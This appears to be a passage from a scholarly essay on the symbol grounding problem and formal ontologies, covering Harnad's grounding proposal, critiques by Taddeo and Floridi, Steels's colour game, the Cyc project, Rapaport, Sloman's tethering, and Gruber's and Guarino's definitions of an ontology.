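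Harnad saw a practical symptom of the problem in the programs of his day. A program could answer questions about a scene sensibly for a while, then turn out to have no record of whether a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. The programmer could add a rule about telephones, but would soon meet another unanticipated case. This is weaker evidence than the dictionary example, because the programmers might just have written too few rules. Language models trained on enormous amounts of text now answer such questions routinely.

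Defenders of symbolic AI, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, usually replied that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad did not dispute this, but thought it left nearly all of the problem unsolved. Attaching a camera to a reasoner does not enable it to identify which of the camera's millions of images show cats. Other critics argued that symbols need no connection to the world because the relations among them are enough to give them meaning.

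Harnad also wrote that the problem is, strictly speaking, one for models of the mind and not for AI in general. If an automated dictionary does its job, there is no reason to demand that its symbols have intrinsic meaning. The same is true of the Gene Ontology, because its users already know what a mitochondrion is. The problem becomes pressing when someone claims that a program understands its terms, or expects it to apply them to things that no person has labelled.

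### From horses to zebras

Harnad built his solution from the bottom up, starting with two human abilities, discrimination and identification. People discriminate when they tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. They identify when they call something a horse rather than a mule, a donkey or a stone.

Harnad proposed iconic representations to explain discrimination. An iconic representation of a horse is an internal analogue of the shape the horse casts on the retina. The system can compare two horses by superimposing their icons and registering how much they differ, without knowing what a horse is.

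Icons are no use for identification because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. A horse seen from behind may look more like a donkey seen from behind than like a horse seen from the front. So the system also needs categorical representations, which keep only the invariant features that reliably distinguish horses from anything they might be confused with. Some detectors for these features may be innate, but Harnad thought that people learn most of them, because evolution could not have supplied detectors for every category people would need.

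The system then attaches an arbitrary name, "horse", to whatever passes the detector. At this stage the name does not yet mean anything. Harnad compares icons to the image in a camera, which nobody would credit with meaning horses, and calls a set of names with detectors "an inert taxonomy". To count as symbols, the names have to combine into statements with a systematic interpretation. Harnad's example of such a combination works like this:

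1. A child learns to recognise horses by sight and to call them "horse".
2. The child learns to recognise stripes in the same way and to call them "stripes".
3. Somebody tells the child that "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes".
4. The child sees a zebra for the first time. Both detectors respond, so the child can call it a zebra.

We can write h(x) for the horse detector's response to a sensory input x, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and s(x) for the stripes detector's response. The child then needs only the definition to get a zebra detector, z(x) = h(x) × s(x), which is 1 only when both h(x) and s(x) are 1. In Harnad's phrase, "zebra" inherits its grounding from the names in its description. He thought the rest of a language could be grounded in the same way, given words such as "not", "and" and "all", for which he proposed no detectors.

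The definition in step 3 also appears in the Chinese dictionary, and an ontology could include it as an axiom that makes I(Zebra) the intersection of I(Horse) and I(Striped). A permutation can move all three of the ontology's sets together and leave the axiom true, whereas the child's word "horse" stays connected to horses because the detector keeps responding to them. Some doubt about reference remains, since anything that sets off a rabbit detector also contains undetached rabbit parts, Quine's alternative translation of "gavagai". But Harnad had said that grounding was meant to guarantee only a connection that does not depend on an outside interpreter, not a unique interpretation.

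Descriptions can also ground words for things that nobody could detect. Harnad's example is the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it. The term is as well grounded as "zebra", provided that "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in the description are grounded. A horse with painted stripes also satisfies the description of a zebra, so the child would need a fuller description, with more grounded words, to exclude it. Harnad expected such revisions. People may first apply "gold" to a shiny yellow metal, then discover fool's gold and have to look for better features, but they can keep the word.

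### What neural networks contribute

The proposal depends on finding the invariant features, and Harnad proposed using neural networks to do this. A network receives icons with feedback about their correct names and adjusts its connection weights until it names every icon in the sample correctly. Symbol systems could combine names into statements, which networks alone could not do, but they lacked the connection between names and things that networks could provide.

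The feedback can come from the consequences of people's actions instead of from a teacher. Harnad imagines a world of only mushrooms, some nourishing and some mildly poisonous. At first they all look alike. People who eat the wrong ones get sick, people who avoid the right ones go hungry, and both consequences train the neural network in their heads. If they move to new territory, the features they learned may mislead them, and they have to learn again. Harnad adds that neural networks are only a candidate, and that any other mechanism that can learn the features would do.

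Some philosophers doubted that such features exist. Wittgenstein had argued that nothing is common to all games, and many psychologists concluded that the members of most everyday categories share no defining features. Harnad replied that sensory categories must have invariants, because otherwise we could not sort things as successfully as we do. Our success does show that something in the input is enough for sorting, but it could be a weighted combination of many features, none of which is present in every horse.

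Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2000), in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, tested whether grounding could pass from simple names to more abstract ones, as it does in the zebra example. Their network had 49 input units for a simulated retina, six for words, and five hidden units between the inputs and the outputs. It learned in three stages. First it sorted images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles that varied in size and position. Then it learned a name for each shape. Finally it learned higher-level words from descriptions alone, such as "square is symmetric" and "rectangle is asymmetric", without images. The researchers called learning from descriptions "symbolic theft" and learning from experience "toil". The simulation shows that the mechanism can work on a very small scale, with categories and names that the experimenters chose.

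### Meaning supplied by the designer

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a review of fifteen years of proposals, Taddeo and Floridi object mainly to the experimenters' part in this. They argue that a solution has to explain how an artificial agent could develop meanings for its symbols from scratch. Under their zero semantical commitment condition, the designer may not build any meanings into the agent, and nobody may supply them later from outside. The agent may have sensors, motors, memory and algorithms, provided that none of these already carries meaning.

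To apply the condition to Harnad's proposal, they imagine a robot called PERC, with a camera and neural networks, and ask how it could arrive at a category such as "quadruped animal". If its networks learn from labelled examples, the people who choose the examples and correct the mistakes supply the category. If the networks look for patterns without labels, someone still has to build in biases that favour some patterns over others, and then check whether the resulting patterns make sense. Otherwise the robot has no basis for treating a white horse's four legs, rather than its colour, as representative of horses.

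Taddeo and Floridi reviewed proposals by Harnad, Mayo, Sun, Davidsson, Vogt, Rosenstein and Cohen, Billard and Dautenhahn, and Varshavskaya. They found that all eight failed the condition.

| Proposal | How symbols were to get their meaning | What the designer supplied, according to Taddeo and Floridi |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Networks learn the invariant features of categories | Labelled examples, or built-in biases |
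| Mayo | The agent forms the categories that help with its tasks | The criteria for what is useful |
| Sun | The agent learns by trial and error, then extracts explicit rules | Goals, rewards and punishments |
| Davidsson | The agent learns a name, a way to recognise instances, and background knowledge | Selected descriptions or classified examples |
| Vogt | Two robots play a game of guessing what a word names | A definition of "symbol" that already includes meaning |
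| Rosenstein and Cohen | A robot groups its actions by plotting distance against time | The coordinate system and the way to read it |
| Billard and Dautenhahn | Eight agents learn words by imitating a ninth | A teacher that knows the whole vocabulary |
| Varshavskaya | Kismet, a robotic head, asks for objects that a trainer has named | Built-in drives, and the trainer's pairing of words with objects |

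Taddeo and Floridi also question what Kismet learned. A trainer shows the robot a green object, says "green", hides the object, and brings it back when Kismet makes a similar sound. This leaves open whether "green" names the colour or just that object, as "Blackie" might name a black dog. Taddeo and Floridi argue that it can only be a proper name, because Kismet has no representation of a class of green things.

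The condition is demanding, and whether a system meets it depends largely on what counts as semantic. Taddeo and Floridi treat built-in feature detectors as semantic resources, but Harnad had written, "It's a mistake to assign semantics to a feature-detector." On his view, a device that responds to edges or stripes is part of the agent's perceptual equipment, which the condition allows. A child would fail the condition, since children are born with a predisposition to learn language and learn it from people who already speak one. Taddeo and Floridi accept this about children, but hold that an explanation of how a robot comes to have any meanings at all cannot assume that the robot starts with the same advantages. Their condition therefore seems right for a theory of how meaning first arose, but too strict as a test of whether a particular system's symbols have meaning.

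In *A Note on the Symbol Grounding Problem and its Solution*, the computer scientist Vasant Honavar pointed out that one can easily imagine a creature whose symbols are connected to the world from birth, without any learning. Evolution would then have grounded the symbols, and it would be unclear whether their meaning belonged to the organism, the species or the genes. Harnad answered in *Harnad responds* that it made little difference to his theory whether learning or evolution had grounded the symbols. Their present connection to their objects was what mattered to him, whatever anyone outside thought they meant.

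Honavar also objected to Harnad's emphasis on analogue processes. If "analogue" means continuous, the theory depends on whether the physical world is continuous, which physicists have not settled. Honavar thought what mattered was a transfer of energy between the system and its surroundings, through which the symbols and outside events affect each other. *Grounding analog computers commentary on Harnad on symbolism-connectionism* supports this by arguing that people impose interpretations on analogue computations just as they do on digital ones. Harnad largely agreed. He had meant only the difference between a physical process and a computer's simulation of it, as between a real planetary system and a simulated one.

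Another commentator, Boyle (1993), doubted in *Transduction and Degree of Grounding* that a physical connection at the edge of a system is enough, and asked whether the effects of grounding go "all the way through". Suppose we attach a good cat detector to our reasoner, so that "Felix is a cat" appears whenever Felix walks past the camera. The reasoner still matches strings exactly as before, and would do the same if the statement had come from a keyboard. Harnad wanted the detectors to keep constraining how the system uses its symbols, but he knew of no formal analysis of such systems.

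### Steels's robots

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, agreed with much of the complaint about designers. In the early 1970s, a robot called Shakey could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid. Its symbols had a working connection to the world, but its programmers had defined "big" and "pyramid" for it. Steels did not think learning from labelled examples solved the problem either, because people still choose the examples and supply the words. A solution would need agents that make their own categories and words.

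In Steels's colour guessing game, two agents in robot bodies walk up to a table with colour samples on it. They begin with no colour categories and no words.

1. The speaker picks a sample and looks for a category that includes it and excludes the other samples on the table. A category is a region around a typical colour, or prototype. If no category will do, the speaker adds a new prototype.
2. The speaker says its word for the category. If it has none, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
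3. The hearer finds the category that it associates with the word, and points to the sample that fits. If the word is new to the hearer, it uses the feedback after the failed game to guess what the word means.
4. If the hearer has pointed to the right sample, both agents raise the score of that link between word and category and lower the scores of its competitors. If not, they lower the score of the link.

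Agents use successful words more, which makes those words more successful still. Twenty agents that played the game repeatedly settled on a shared vocabulary and came to succeed almost every time. Their colour categories also grew more alike. Agents that only practised telling colours apart, without talking about them, learned to do so, but their categories varied more.

These experiments answer some of Taddeo and Floridi's objections. No teacher knew the vocabulary in advance, and the experimenters did not set the boundaries between colours. They did choose the samples and design the game, the procedure for forming prototypes and the rule for adjusting scores. They also defined success as pointing to the right sample. Taddeo and Floridi had rejected Sun's proposal because the programmer set the goals, and the same objection would apply here. Steels could fairly reply that every animal has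 needs it did not choose.

The result also covers only part of language. Steels limited his claim to what he called groundable symbols, and said that perception would never ground words such as "serendipity" or "holy water". In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi thought research was most needed on the step from naming things that are present to relating symbols to each other. Steels had also built robots with grammar and spatial language, but the agents in the colour game never describe one colour in terms of another. An ontology consists almost entirely of statements that relate one term to another, and has no means of picking out a colour.

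### Grounding and meaning

Harnad did not think that a robot with grounded symbols would necessarily mean anything by them. He set a much higher standard than the colour game, requiring a robot whose abilities with both language and objects would be indistinguishable from a person's. When such a robot produces the sentence "the cat is on the mat", it can also find the cat, and it will go on picking out cats whether or not anyone interprets its symbol "cat" as meaning cats. Harnad was willing to bet that a robot like this would have a mind, but held that nobody could prove it. Nor could anyone prove that a system without grounding lacks one. In his reply to Honavar, he allowed that there might be "nobody home" even in the grounded robot, in which case its symbols would be connected to cats without really being about them.

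He still held this view much later. In *The Syntactic Web* (2018), a post on his blog Skywritings directed mainly at the Semantic Web, Harnad describes grounding as a link between symbols and their referents that falls short of meaning. He suspects that what is missing has to do with consciousness, which may be an insoluble problem. He also denies that a logician's interpretation could supply it, arguing that model theory only matches one syntactic object with another. That is too strong, because the intended interpretation of "Cat" is a set of animals, not strings. But a set of strings can often satisfy the axioms just as well, as Herbrand's models made of names show.

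If Harnad is right, it is much easier to test whether an ontology has been grounded than whether its terms mean anything to the system using it. One can show the system some animals and see whether it applies "Cat" to the cats. There is no comparable test for whether the word means anything to the system, and Harnad does not expect cognitive science to find one.

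## The 1990s: can enough axioms supply their own meaning?

Hayes had hoped that a dense enough set of axioms would narrow down what "liquid" stands for. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a similar but much larger project called Cyc, short for "encyclopedia". It was meant to contain much of what everybody knows, written by hand in a form that a program could reason with.

### A million pieces of common sense

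Lenat made the case for Cyc with Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that such programs perform well mainly because of the amount of knowledge they contain about their subject, and that clever reasoning methods matter much less. A journal version followed in 1991.

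One piece of evidence was Dendral, a program that works out how the atoms in a molecule are connected. For a compound with the formula C20H43N, geometry alone left 42,867,912 candidates. Rules about how many bonds an atom can form reduced them to 14,715,814. Rules for reading a mass spectrum and some basic chemistry cut that to 1,074,648, and rules for reading a second kind of spectrum left just one. Axioms eliminate interpretations in a similar way, but Dendral was choosing among arrangements of atoms, not interpretations of its symbols. Chemists had already settled what "C" and "H" stood for, and the program's rules could not have done so.

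Expert systems were also brittle. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. People avoid such mistakes by using general knowledge or analogies with other things they know. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a program would need somewhat under a million frames to do the same. A frame is a record about one concept, with slots for its attributes. They expected this work to take about two hundred person-years, $50 million and a decade, and wrote that they were "betting our professional lives" on the hypotheses behind the plan. They expected that the program would then learn faster by reading than from people typing, and would do its own research once it had caught up with human knowledge.

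Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking mainly for what the writer had taken for granted. If an article says that industry consumes coke to turn ore into metal, the writer expects the reader to realise that coke and ore are each worth less than metal. Lenat (1995) gives other examples in *CYC*, such as that you have to be awake to eat and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts.

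By then the team had replaced frames with a more expressive logical language, because statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" were awkward to express in frames. Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms, but Lenat thought the exact number of axioms was unimportant. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and the team used a single axiom to state that any two of them are more or less unconnected unless one is a kind of the other. Without it, they might have needed another million rules like "surgeons are rarely masons". The number of axioms is therefore a poor measure of how much an ontology excludes.

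Cyc's entries contained much more than labels. According to Legg, Cyc has separate terms for "tree" the plant and "tree" the branching structure, and its axioms about the plant include that it is made largely of wood and that cutting it down destroys it. A reader might well guess from such axioms what the term meant, even if it had an arbitrary name.

### Smith's reply

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith answered the 1991 version in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia". Legg quotes his complaint that Cyc's developers had "left out the middle part". They had gone straight from a broad intuition about human knowledge to details such as slot inheritance, through which the frame for cats gets values from the frame for animals. The middle part would be a theory of what knowledge is and how a frame comes to be about anything.

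Smith's essay also criticized Cyc's reliance on explicit representation and its treatment of context, use and engagement with the world. The project's history is relevant to each of these criticisms.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had a practical reason for making knowledge explicit. A program can check, correct and generalise a rule more easily when the rule is stored as an object it can inspect than when it is embedded in a procedure.

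Cyc's treatment of context changed a good deal. The axiom about noses is false in total darkness, and the one about hearts is false during heart surgery. By 1995 the team had put every assertion into one or more explicit contexts, each with its own assumptions. A program that carried an assertion from one context to another also had to carry over any assumptions that the two did not share. This works for contexts that somebody has described, but the program still has to identify the context it is in. One of Lenat's examples suggests how much that depends on use. A trainee air traffic controller asks, "What is Flight 803's destination?" The question might concern today's plane, which has just been diverted, or the regular route, and the right answer might be a runway, an airport, a city or a country, depending on what the trainee is trying to do.

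Engagement with the world is the hardest of the four for Cyc. Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded in 1987 that perception and movement might lie outside their principle. They responded by describing perception, emotion and motion in enough detail for the system "to understand humans doing those things". In the same paper they observed that ordinary prose is full of metaphors, which "bottom out" in bodily notions such as up, inside, cold and pain. If so, Cyc would be in the position of Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary, because it would get from descriptions the basic concepts that people get from having bodies.

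They regarded even this kind of objection as an engineering problem, to be settled by building the system and seeing what went wrong. That is a reasonable way to find out whether Cyc could make sense of a newspaper, but it could hardly settle whether "cold" means anything to Cyc, since a description of feeling cold only adds more axioms.

### How the bet turned out

In 1995 Lenat thought Cyc was close to being able to begin learning by reading. Legg reports that the company developing it kept postponing this point, and that encoding a chemistry textbook in a public trial cost an estimated $10,000 a page. Cyc had some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that was meant to find patients for clinical studies and give the chain of reasoning behind each choice. Lenat died in 2023.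 In *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project, Liu found no evidence that it had ever reached general intelligence.

| | Concepts | Axioms | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, 1987 (Lenat and Feigenbaum) | under 1 million frames | no figure | about 200 person-years |
| 1995 (Lenat) | about 100,000 | about 1 million | about 100 person-years |
| 2004 (Legg) | over 600,000 | over 2 million | over 700 person-years |
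| After 40 years (Liu) | no figure | 30 million | 2,000 person-years |

The project took ten times the estimated labour and cost $200 million, four times the estimate. Lenat had also argued that statistics about words could not determine who "they" are in a sentence like "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Language models now resolve such sentences, so hand-written axioms were not a precondition for reading.

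None of this shows that Cyc's terms lacked meaning. A project can fail because it is slow and expensive, and people who think structure is enough for meaning could say that Cyc never had enough structure, or had the wrong kind.

### Rapaport's syntactic semantics

William Rapaport, who works in both computer science and philosophy, took the second line in effect, by asking for a structure that includes symbols produced by the senses. In *Syntactic semantics* (1988) he had already argued that the kind of interpretation needed to understand language is itself a matter of manipulating symbols. Rapaport (2000), in *How to Pass a Turing Test*, develops the argument as follows:

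1. Take some markers, meaning symbols considered apart from any meaning. Syntax is the study of relations among markers. Semantics is the study of relations between markers and other things, their meanings.
2. Suppose we bring the meanings into the system as additional markers. The relation between a word and its meaning is then a relation between two markers, so it has become syntax.
3. This is what happens when people learn words. Someone points at a tree and says "tree". The light produces one pattern of activity in the learner's brain, the sound produces another, and the learner links the two patterns. Both are inside the head.
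4. A computer can do likewise. Cassie, a program that Rapaport worked on, builds nodes for sentences and nodes for pictures in a single network and connects them.

Searle had complained that nothing in the Chinese Room connects the squiggles to hamburgers. Rapaport replies that we could pass in a hamburger with the right squiggle attached, but then the hamburger would be in the room too, and the connection would again be internal.

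Rapaport thinks people are always connected to the tree itself indirectly. If you look at a small light with one eye and then the other, it appears in slightly different places, and if you cross your eyes, you see two of it. Since there is only one light, he concludes that you are directly aware of an internal image. Many philosophers reject this inference and would say that you see the light itself, but it misleadingly looks like two.

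A second argument does not depend on it. We often understand one domain through another, as when we translate English sentences into logic to understand them. We might understand the logic through a third domain, but eventually we have to reach one that we understand in its own terms. Rapaport holds that understanding a domain in its own terms can only mean being fluent in manipulating its markers. This argument is weaker against Harnad than against Searle, because the chain could also end in Harnad's detectors, which respond to things like horses without interpreting anything.

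A reviewer had objected to Rapaport that associating a word with a representation gives the word meaning only because the representation is related to something outside the agent. Rapaport agreed that outside objects cause the internal markers, but thought that we can ignore those causes when explaining how an agent thinks. Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, objected that Rapaport's earlier work convinces only people who already assume strong AI. A similar objection applies to step 3, which treats brain activity only as markers. Rapaport calls it "a big 'if'" whether cognitive science will find algorithms for cognition.

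Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that Cyc, as Lenat built it, understands. Cyc had descriptions of seeing instead of nodes for pictures like Cassie's. Rapaport also required a system that understands to do much more, including revising its beliefs, making plans, following other people's plans and learning.

Rapaport does not discuss permuted interpretations in his paper, but they limit his claim that syntax is enough for semantics. If we reinterpret Cassie's nodes so that the one for "tree" stands for stones, all her nodes and the links between them stay the same. The network therefore does not determine what "tree" refers to. Rapaport can accept this because he sets outside causes aside, but then syntax is enough for semantics only in the sense of understanding from within, and the question of reference is still open.

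The other difficulty is internal to Rapaport's theory, which holds that a node's meaning consists essentially of its relations to all the other nodes. Suppose a network represents only that cats and dogs are separate kinds of animal. Swapping the nodes for "cat" and "dog" leaves the network unchanged, so the two would have the same meaning. Attaching a picture node to each does not help, because we can swap those too, unless the pictures differ in structure, say because only one is linked to a node for retractable claws. Perfect symmetries like this may be very rare in a network the size of a person's knowledge, but the theory works only if there are none between words that differ in meaning.

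### Tethering a theory

The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a middle course called symbol tethering, which he contrasted with symbol grounding in *Getting meaning off the ground*, a talk first given in 2002. On this view, the structure of a theory largely determines what its terms mean, and a few links to observation reduce the remaining ambiguity. We do not build up the theory's concepts one at a time from experience.

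The contrast matters most for things nobody perceives. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an undetected particle carries off the energy that seemed to vanish in a form of radioactive decay. Physicists called it the neutrino and reasoned about it successfully for about 25 years before anyone detected one.

Harnad would ground the concept of a neutrino through descriptions. In *Vector Grounding?*, a post on his blog, he says that language can ground words indirectly, as long as the grounding is not indirect "all the way down". But a description of the neutrino uses words like "charge", "energy" and "spin", and physicists explain those partly in terms of one another. Philosophers of science spent decades trying to define such words entirely in terms of what people can observe, and most gave up. Harnad can reply that grounding never required translation into words for sensations,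 but he still has to explain how a word like "charge" is grounded when its description contains other words of the same sort.

On Rapaport's account, "neutrino" gets its meaning from its place in the network, just as "tree" does, except that it has no picture attached. But "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things give off, also has a place in a network. Nothing inside the network need show that "neutrino" refers to something and "phlogiston" does not.

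Tethering can make that distinction, because the links may fail to hold. A world of six things can show how much the links achieve. It contains two flashes in a detector, the two neutrinos that caused them, a third neutrino that passed through without a trace, and a photon that nobody noticed. According to the theory, every flash is caused by a neutrino, and no neutrino is a flash or a photon. Each permutation of the six things gives an interpretation under which the theory is still true.

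| What we hold fixed | Permutations left | What "neutrino" can stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 720 | Any three of the six things |
| Each of the two flashes | 24 | Any three of the four unseen things |
| The flashes, and what "causes" stands for | 2 | The three neutrinos; or the two that caused flashes and the photon |

Two observations of the flashes rule out 696 of the 720 permutations. More theory could not have ruled out any of them, so Sloman has to concede that structure and links have different roles. The structure determines the pattern, including that flashes have causes of a certain kind, and the links determine which parts of the world the pattern applies to. Since neither can replace the other, it is hard to say which does "most of the work".

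The third row also depends on neutrinos causing flashes, but we observe only the flashes. People presumably learn what causing is from pushing and spilling things, and then extend the word to unseen cases. This brings back the dispute between Putnam and Lewis over whether a causal link is just more theory. Even if the meaning of "cause" is settled, one wrong interpretation remains. The problem extends beyond this example, since almost all neutrinos pass through the Earth without interacting with anything. Ruling out the wrong interpretation takes something like Lewis's preference for natural classes, because two neutrinos and a photon are a less natural group than three neutrinos.

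A mortgage is imperceptible for a different reason. Two people signing papers in a bank look the same whether the papers are for a mortgage or a lease. We can define a mortgage as a loan secured on property, the way Harnad defined a zebra, but defining "loan" requires "owe", and owing has no characteristic look. A child might learn "owe" from what happens when people do not give things back. That would fit Harnad's view that consequences can train a category, though the consequences here are other people's demands and complaints.

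Structure goes further towards fixing the meaning of "mortgage" than of "neutrino". Neutrinos existed before physics, but the law creates mortgages by laying down who has which rights and duties, and whatever fills that role is a mortgage. Suppose Ann has a mortgage on 12 Mill Lane. A permutation might replace the mortgage with the number 7 and change what "borrower" and "secured on" stand for to match. In physics, such a replacement would be a plain error. A bank does much the same when it files a loan as record 7, which is harmless as long as the record leads to the right borrower and the right house.

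If a permutation exchanges Ann with her neighbour, every axiom about mortgages and every record in the bank's database remains true, but under the new interpretation the neighbour owes the money. In practice, the bank rules out this interpretation by writing to Ann, taking payments from her account and, if she stops paying, asking a court for her house.

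## 1993 to 2024: how ontologists define the meaning of their terms

The people who run the bank work out who Ann is, so its database needs no way to identify her. Tom Gruber, a computer scientist at Stanford, relied on people in much the same way when he gave ontologies their best-known definition. *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) defines an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization".

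### Gruber's specification

Gruber used "conceptualization" to mean the objects, concepts and relations that somebody presumes to exist in some area of interest. He wanted programs written in different languages to be able to share knowledge. One of his examples is a planning program that other programs could call over a network. Its users would need to know what "event" and "resource" mean in that program before they could send it a problem.

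Each of Gruber's definitions has two parts, an English text describing what the term is meant to denote and axioms that constrain its use. His software, Ontolingua, translated the axioms into several other languages. It passed the English on, uninterpreted, to any system that had a place for documentation, and Gruber was surprised that many had none. Programs therefore used only the axioms, not the text that described what the terms stood for.

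The axioms could leave much of a term's meaning open. In one of Gruber's examples, the axiom for "connects", a relation between parts of a device, requires that if x connects to y, then both are components and neither is a subpart of the other. This is only a necessary condition, so many other relations also satisfy the axiom, including "has no part in common with", which would make a pump in Oslo connected to a valve in Lima. The English text calls "connects" the most general connection relation between components, so readers must already know what a connection is for the text to help them.

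A program commits to an ontology, in Gruber's sense, if its observable behaviour is consistent with the axioms. Other programs can send it statements and queries without knowing how it works inside. We can therefore test commitment, but only through the statements that go in and out. A program could pass the test under any interpretation that makes the axioms true, including one in which the terms stand for numbers. Gruber adds in a footnote that it is of course the programmers who commit to using the terms consistently and "share the meanings".

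On his website, Gruber calls this the "fabled definition" and reports that the article became the most cited in its journal's history. In *What is an Ontology?* (2018), Fabian Neuhaus, who works on the foundations of ontologies, thinks the definition explains very little. He compares it to defining the inch by the speed of light for Edward II's subjects, who measured inches in barleycorns. A definition is useful only if people understand it better than the word it defines, and "conceptualization" is more obscure than "ontology".

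### Guarino's intended models

The Italian researcher Nicola Guarino tried to make the obscure word "conceptualization" precise. A standard AI textbook had defined a conceptualization as a set of things and the relations among them. In *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, Guarino (1998) objected that such a relation describes only one state of affairs. If block a is on block b and nothing else is stacked, the relation "on" contains only the pair (a, b). Restacking the blocks changes the set of pairs but not the meaning of "on".

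Guarino's solution was to take every possible arrangement into account. He had published an early version with two co-authors (Guarino, Carrara and Giaretta (1994), in *Formalizing Ontological Commitments*, define a commitment as a constraint on a language's models). The 1998 version goes as follows:

1. Let D be a set of things, and W the set of all the states they could be in, called possible worlds.
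2. A conceptual relation ρ assigns to each world w the set ρ(w) of pairs that it applies to in that world. For a class, ρ(w) is a set of single things.
3. A conceptualization consists of D, W and some conceptual relations.
4. An ontological commitment K assigns a thing in D to each name in a language, and a conceptual relation to each class or relation term.
5. An intended model is an interpretation that agrees with K about a single world w. Each name stands for the thing that K assigns to it, and each other term stands for its ρ(w).

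An ontology is then a set of axioms designed so that its models come as close as possible to the intended models.

For example, three blocks of the same size can form one stack of three in six ways, form a stack of two with one block apart in six ways, or all stand apart. If "on" is the only term, these 13 worlds give 13 intended models. Without axioms, however, "on" has 2⁹ = 512 interpretations, because it can be true or false of each of the nine ordered pairs of blocks, counting each block paired with itself.

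| Axiom added | Example of what it excludes | Interpretations left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 512 |
| Nothing is on itself | a on a | 64 |
| Nothing is on two things, and no two things are on the same thing | a on b and also on c | 18 |
| If x is on y, then y is not on x | a on b, b on a | 15 |
| There is no ring of three | a on b, b on c, c on a | 13 |

An ontology with only the first axiom admits 51 unintended models. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) uses the word "underperforms" for a theory that, like this one, admits undesired interpretations. With all four axioms, the ontology admits exactly the intended models on these blocks.

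The axioms still do not determine that "on" means on, even though they appear to succeed completely. Suppose another author uses "on" to mean "directly under". In the world where a rests on b, this author's term applies to (b, a) instead of (a, b). The normal term also applies to (b, a), but in the world where b rests on a. Turning every stack upside down gives the same 13 arrangements in a different order, so both authors have the same 13 intended models. They disagree about every world that contains a stack, but no axiom about "on" alone could satisfy one author without satisfying the other.

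Guarino made the general point that a set of intended models "just excludes some absurd interpretations" without really describing what the vocabulary means, because one cannot tell from the set which relation belongs to which world. An ontology is therefore two steps away from a conceptualization, since it approximates the intended models, which only weakly characterise the conceptualization.

His remedy was to enlarge the domain, for instance by including the places where blocks can be. We could then tell from each model which world it describes, and an ontology with exactly the intended models would be "perfect". Adding just the table lets us state that every block is on exactly one thing, either another block or the table. This rules out the upside-down reading, because the top block in a stack is not under anything. But the permutation proof shows that no ontology can be perfect in the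 strict sense. If we swap the table with block a throughout, every axiom stays true, but the word "table" now stands for a block.

This matters when systems exchange data. Guarino argued that two systems with the same vocabulary can agree only if their intended models overlap, and that their ontologies may share models even when their intended models do not overlap. The blocks example shows that even complete overlap does not guarantee agreement. If one author's program sends "a is on b" to the other's robot arm, the arm will put b on a, and neither program will detect a contradiction.

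Guarino recommended that communities agree on one top-level ontology of very general terms such as "object" and "event" instead of joining many small ones. But a shared understanding of these terms may be the hardest to assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* notes that a listener will probably know enough to understand "Mount Kilimanjaro", but that "object" is more problematic. Guarino expected detailed ontologies to be used for reference and for building consensus. He expected programs to run mostly on coarse ontologies, which have few axioms and are meant for users who already agree on what the terms mean.

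In 2009 Guarino, Daniel Oberle and Steffen Staab published a fuller account. Barton and colleagues quote them as saying that axioms cannot fully characterise the commitment of primitive terms, from which an ontology builds all its other definitions, so "sharing of conceptualizations is at best partial". This is a considerable concession, because they defined ontologies partly by their role in sharing.

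Neuhaus had long thought the 2009 account the best available, but *On the Definition of ‘Ontology’* raises six objections to it. Some concern technical faults that Guarino's supporters could repair by adjusting the definition. It requires an ontology's models to come as close "as possible" to the intended ones, so anything with a missing axiom is not an ontology, which rules out nearly all of them. The intended models also all share one fixed domain. An ontology of subway systems would therefore have to cover every possible passenger, and should include an axiom that at least 7.5 billion things exist. Since the definition assumes the models of first-order logic, it also excludes everything written in OWL, whose models have a different form.

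Other objections concern what people have in their heads. Neuhaus knows that aspens and birches are different deciduous trees with white bark, but cannot tell them apart in a forest. If his concept of a birch were a function that picks out the birches in every possible world, he could tell them apart. He could learn the difference by studying their leaves, which would improve his concept without changing which trees are birches. Meanwhile he relies on people who know more. The Gene Ontology involves the same reliance on others on a large scale, because no single biologist has a conceptualization that matches all of it.

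An author can evidently use "birch" for birches without being able to identify them, and in that case the word's reference must depend partly on experts and on the trees. The author therefore cannot specify the function ρ simply by consulting their own mind, although this does not refute Guarino's formalism as a description of what a term applies to.

### Smith's appeal to universals

Barry Smith, a philosopher who helped build several biomedical ontologies, wrote *Beyond Concepts* (2004) for the same conference at which Gärdenfors proposed geometry in place of axioms. Smith argued that the terms of a scientific ontology refer to universals rather than concepts. A universal is what all whales, or all enzymes, have in common, whether or not anybody has a concept of it.

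Smith gives the biological example "lytic vacuole is_a vacuole". If terms refer to concepts, this sentence is about language, and reports that one phrase has a narrower meaning than another for some group of people. But biologists want it to be about vacuoles, which are compartments inside cells. Smith also asks how one could evaluate an ontology that merely specified somebody's conceptualization, since describing knowledge would then be no different from describing a widespread false belief. He distinguishes good ontologies from bad ones by whether all their general terms correspond to universals.

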